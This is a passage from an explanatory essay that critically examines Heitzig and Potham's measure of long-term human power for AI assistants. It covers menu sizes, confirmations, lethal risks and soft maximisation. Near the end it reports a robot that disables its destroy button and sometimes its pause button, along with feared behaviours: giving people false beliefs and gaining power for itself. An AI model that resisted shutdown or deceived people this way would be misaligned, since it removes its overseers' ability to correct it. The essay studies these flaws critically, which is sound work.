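Here t is the number of steps into the future, and γ_r is the robot's own discount factor, which sets how much weight it gives to people's later power. Raising η makes the robot more averse to periods of low power, even if periods of high power follow. Raising ρ makes it more averse to gambles.

With one person and ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the robot tries to keep an accumulated penalty low. The penalty at each step is 2^(−I), or one divided by the effective number of goals the person can reach. It is ¼ for someone with four goals and about a thousandth for someone with 1,024, so going from four goals to eight reduces the penalty far more than going from 1,024 to a million.

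### How many options to offer

Suppose a robot can decide how many options, k, to offer a person, each of which reaches a different goal. A channel-capacity maximiser would offer as many as it could. Heitzig and Potham model the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they usually choose the best option but sometimes a worse one. The number β measures how rational they are. In this example they are e^β times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular wrong one, so

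C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C

Each new option adds a goal and also another way to go wrong. The score is highest when

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

rounded to a whole number. The table uses β = 3, which makes the right option about 20 times as likely as any particular wrong one, and ζ = 2.

| Options | Chance of choosing the intended one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
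|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 1,024 | 2% | −1.40 | 10.00 |

The robot would most likely offer 19 options. Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, and it does rule out the menu of 1,024. But a person offered 19 options would get the wrong thing nearly half the time, which is arguably overwhelming already. Going from 10 options to 19 gains only 0.15 bits and lowers the chance of success from 69 to 53 per cent.

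At the best menu size, the chance of success is always roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, however rational the person is. At ζ = 2, that is one half. A more rational person gets a longer menu, so with β = 5 the robot would offer about 147 options, but the person would still choose the wrong one about half the time. A success rate of 90 per cent would require ζ to be about 10, and 99 per cent would require about 100, but either value would lose the symmetry that was the reason for choosing ζ = 2. Choosing wrongly half the time may be tolerable in return for a long menu when a mistake only means getting the wrong soup, but not when it could injure someone, as with heavy machinery.

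### How many times to ask

In the confirmation example, a person wants the robot to do A or B. The robot chooses a number k and commits to acting once the person has given the same command k times in a row. Each command takes one time step and is wrong with probability ε. If the commands in a round don't all match, the round starts again.

A round succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. With probability ε^k every command in it is wrong, and the robot does the wrong thing. With the remaining probability, q, the commands are mixed and everybody tries again. Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on gives

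C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k q)

For a fairly patient person, with γ_h = 0.99, who gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, the results are:

| Commands required | Capability | Individual power at ζ = 2 (bits) | Chance of the wrong action | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 | 0.14% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.82 | 0.015% | 6.1 |

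Two commands are best, so the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys. When γ_h is close to one, the best number is roughly

k = ln(1 − γ_h) / ln ε

which is exactly 2 here and rises to 3 if γ_h is 0.999. An impatient person with γ_h = 0.9 would do better if the robot obeyed at once. With γ_h = 0.99, an error rate of 30 per cent makes three commands best. But at 49 per cent the best number is one again, because the person would so often fail to confirm a correct command. The 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, arrived at three commands instead of two for the standard case because it didn't discount the time spent on the first round.

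Heitzig and Potham contrast this robot with a channel-capacity maximiser, which "would not worry about human mistakes" and so would have no reason to ask. This is true if the channel starts with the command the person gives. If it started with the person's intention and the horizon were long enough, one confirmation would raise capacity from 0.53 to 0.91 bits for this decision. The robot's reason to ask therefore comes largely from modelling human mistakes, and would remain if the robot still modelled them but maximised channel capacity instead.

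The formula depends on the person's patience and error rate but not on what A and B are. A robot that followed it would ask for one confirmation whether it was about to dim a lamp or demolish a house. Heitzig and Potham simplified the example by setting γ_r to zero, so that the robot's objective includes only the person's power at that moment. They expect a robot whose objective includes later power to ask more often, especially before irreversible actions, because the person can still choose while the robot waits.

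The example also assumes that errors are independent, but mistakes like the Citigroup trader's are not. If all of the 10 per cent were such mistakes, asking for a second command would catch none of them and add a delay, lowering capability from 0.891 to 0.882.

### The panel and the lever again

In the menu example, each extra option makes errors more likely. On the panel with 1,024 buttons, the person slips on 10 per cent of presses, and nothing in the example ties that rate to the number of buttons. With ζ = 2, individual power is

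log₂ 1,024 + 2 log₂ 0.9 = 9.70 bits

while the panel with 4 buttons and 1 per cent slips scores 1.97 bits. The channel capacities were 8.53 and 1.90 bits, so the new measure favours the large panel slightly more than the old one did. A fixed slip rate costs a fixed amount, here 0.30 bits, and every doubling of the number of buttons still adds a full bit. The person would have to slip on about 94 per cent of presses on the large panel before the small one scored higher, compared with 72 per cent when capacity was the score. At the original slip rates, ζ would have to be about 58 to reverse the ranking.

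Heitzig and Potham use a fixed error rate in their confirmation example and a rising one in their menu example. If they had used a fixed rate for the menu too, the robot would have offered as many options as it could.

The new measure, individual power, corrects one of the odder results for the panel. Channel capacity rose from 8.53 to 10 bits when every slip killed the person in a different, recognisable way. In the same case, individual power rises by less than 0.02 bits, even if each manner of death counts as a goal, because somebody who wanted a particular death could bring it about only by slipping.

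On the lever that moves a heavy load, errors do grow with sensitivity. Suppose the person can push up to two units in either direction, with a typical tremor of 0.1 units, and each goal is to stop the load within a given one-unit stretch of floor. At a gain of 1, the person can almost always reach any of four stretches, which gives 2 bits of power. Power peaks at about 3.3 bits, at a gain of roughly 3.6, where the load stops in the intended stretch 84 per cent of the time. At a gain of 10, the success rate is 38 per cent and power falls to 2.6 bits. At a gain of 100, the success rate is 4 per cent and power is −0.7 bits.

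An assistant that maximised this score would turn the amplifier up a little and then stop, whereas one that maximised channel capacity would always have a reason to turn it up further. But if the assistant's model of the person left out the tremor, it would give the person a score of 8.6 bits at a gain of 100, and one more bit each time the gain doubled. The measure therefore discourages hypersensitivity when greater sensitivity makes people fail more often and the robot's model of people includes that effect.

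### When a slip is a disaster

Unlike individual power at a single moment, long-term power distinguishes a slip that turns the lights green from one that kills, because a dead person can no longer steer the world towards any goal. If a dead person counts as having 0 bits of power, and ξ, η and ρ all equal 1, each step after death adds a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.255 for a step at the small panel and 0.0012 for a step at the large panel.

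The robot would then move somebody from the small panel to the large one if the move carried a risk of death below 25 per cent. An assistant that considered only the next state's channel capacity would accept a risk of up to 78 per cent. Raising either η or ρ to 2 lowers the robot's limit to 6.5 per cent. If the risk recurs at every step, a robot with γ_r = 0.99 accepts up to 0.34 per cent per step, about a tenth of what an assistant that added up bits would accept.

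These are still alarming risks to take for a larger panel, but they are high mainly because the person starts with so little power. The robot can't push the cost below zero however many options it adds, so with these parameters no improvement could justify a one-off risk of death greater than 2^(−I), where I is the power the person already has. That limit is 50 per cent for somebody with 1 bit, 0.1 per cent for somebody with 10 bits and about one in a million for somebody with 20. For an assistant that added up bits, enough extra bits could justify almost any risk.

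This is the proposal's best protection against a lethal hypersensitive world, and it works for people who already have many options. It works much less well for prisoners or people with severe paralysis, because the robot might accept dangerous gambles on their behalf. They would presumably want to decide for themselves whether to take such risks, as some do when they choose risky operations.

The protection also depends on whether the robot still counts people after they die. If it dropped them from the sum, a death would raise the combined score, because P is higher when fewer people contribute. Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed in their model and acknowledge that deciding whom to count will be hard in very large settings.

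A subtler problem is that a goal counts as reached even if it comes true without the person's help. Imagine a television that shows each of 100 channels in turn, one per time step, and has no remote control. A viewer who wants a particular channel only has to wait. If each channel is a possible goal, with γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the viewer has 5.4 bits of power without doing anything. With a remote control that works in one step, they would have 6.6 bits. Similarly, if things a person might have wanted keep coming true after their death, the person doesn't count as powerless, and the robot has less reason to keep them alive.

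The 2025 paper avoids the television problem by recommending that every possible course of events fulfil exactly one goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires only that every state fulfil at least one goal, so the problem can arise again.

Smaller disasters still reduce measured power very little. If a slip deletes the only copy of a novel, the writer loses the goal of publishing it. Because every goal counts equally, someone who can reliably reach 1,024 goals loses only 0.0014 bits. A slip that kills somebody else does matter, since the total includes that person's power.

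All of these calculations need a good estimate of how often people slip. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't. A robot that assumed people never slip would see no danger in the lethal button and would install it.

A Boltzmann model can make the same error less obviously. In this model, the more an action reduces a person's chance of reaching their goal, the less likely they are to choose it. Suppose β is 10 and the person can try again after pressing a harmless wrong button, but pressing a fatal one reduces their chance of success to zero. Pressing the fatal button is then about 22,000 times less likely than pressing the right one. This may be reasonable for errors of judgement, but a trembling finger is as likely to hit a fatal neighbouring button as a harmless one.

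Heitzig and Potham sketch a fuller model that mixes habitual behaviour with deliberate choice and lets a person's rationality depend on the situation. They suggest estimating it from observations and cite a study that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. If people choose less well under strain, the robot has a reason to keep them out of stressful situations, including a world that reacts violently to every gesture.

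### Softness, off switches and tests

Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximise long-term power outright. They expect that the measure "will almost certainly miss" some important aspects of power, and that a robot pushing the score as high as possible might drive those aspects to terrible values. They therefore recommend soft maximisation, in which the robot chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. The probability of an action is proportional to

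2^(β_r × Q)

where Q is the long-term power that the robot expects to follow from it, in bits, and β_r sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. With β_r = 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely.

Softness helps when the robot's estimates are off by a fraction of a bit, but it does little against large errors. Suppose a robot wrongly believes that the large panel is perfectly safe. With ξ, η and ρ at 1, a permanent move there appears to add 7.7 bits of long-term power, and at β_r = 5 the robot is about 400 billion times as likely to make the move as not to.

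A robot that protects people from irreversible harm can also prevent them from making a permanent decision about the robot. In another example, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose the robot's help if they destroyed it. When Heitzig and Potham gave the person 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot also disabled the pause button if it expected the person to press it more than about one time in eleven.

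Heitzig and Potham list other behaviour that might be unwelcome. The robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped everyone to reach their goals, and it might gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone. They suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down or begin working against human power at any moment, to keep people from depending on it too much.

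*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) reports the only experiment so far, which used a small grid world. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of the grid, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging, but an assistant that maximised empowerment would also have had a reason to open the door. The grid offered no way to make the world more sensitive to the person's actions, and a wrong step only delayed the person, so the experiment didn't test the features that distinguish the new measure from empowerment.

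Heitzig and Potham plan a further paper on estimating the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation, which might eventually allow tests with people. Above all, they ask for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make the system fail. They worry that training could lead to "wishful thinking", a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and especially of human behaviour. Underestimating people's slips would be one of the most convenient errors. Heitzig has presented *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* in an online seminar series on AI safety guarantees, but there is no known published critique or independent test of the measure.
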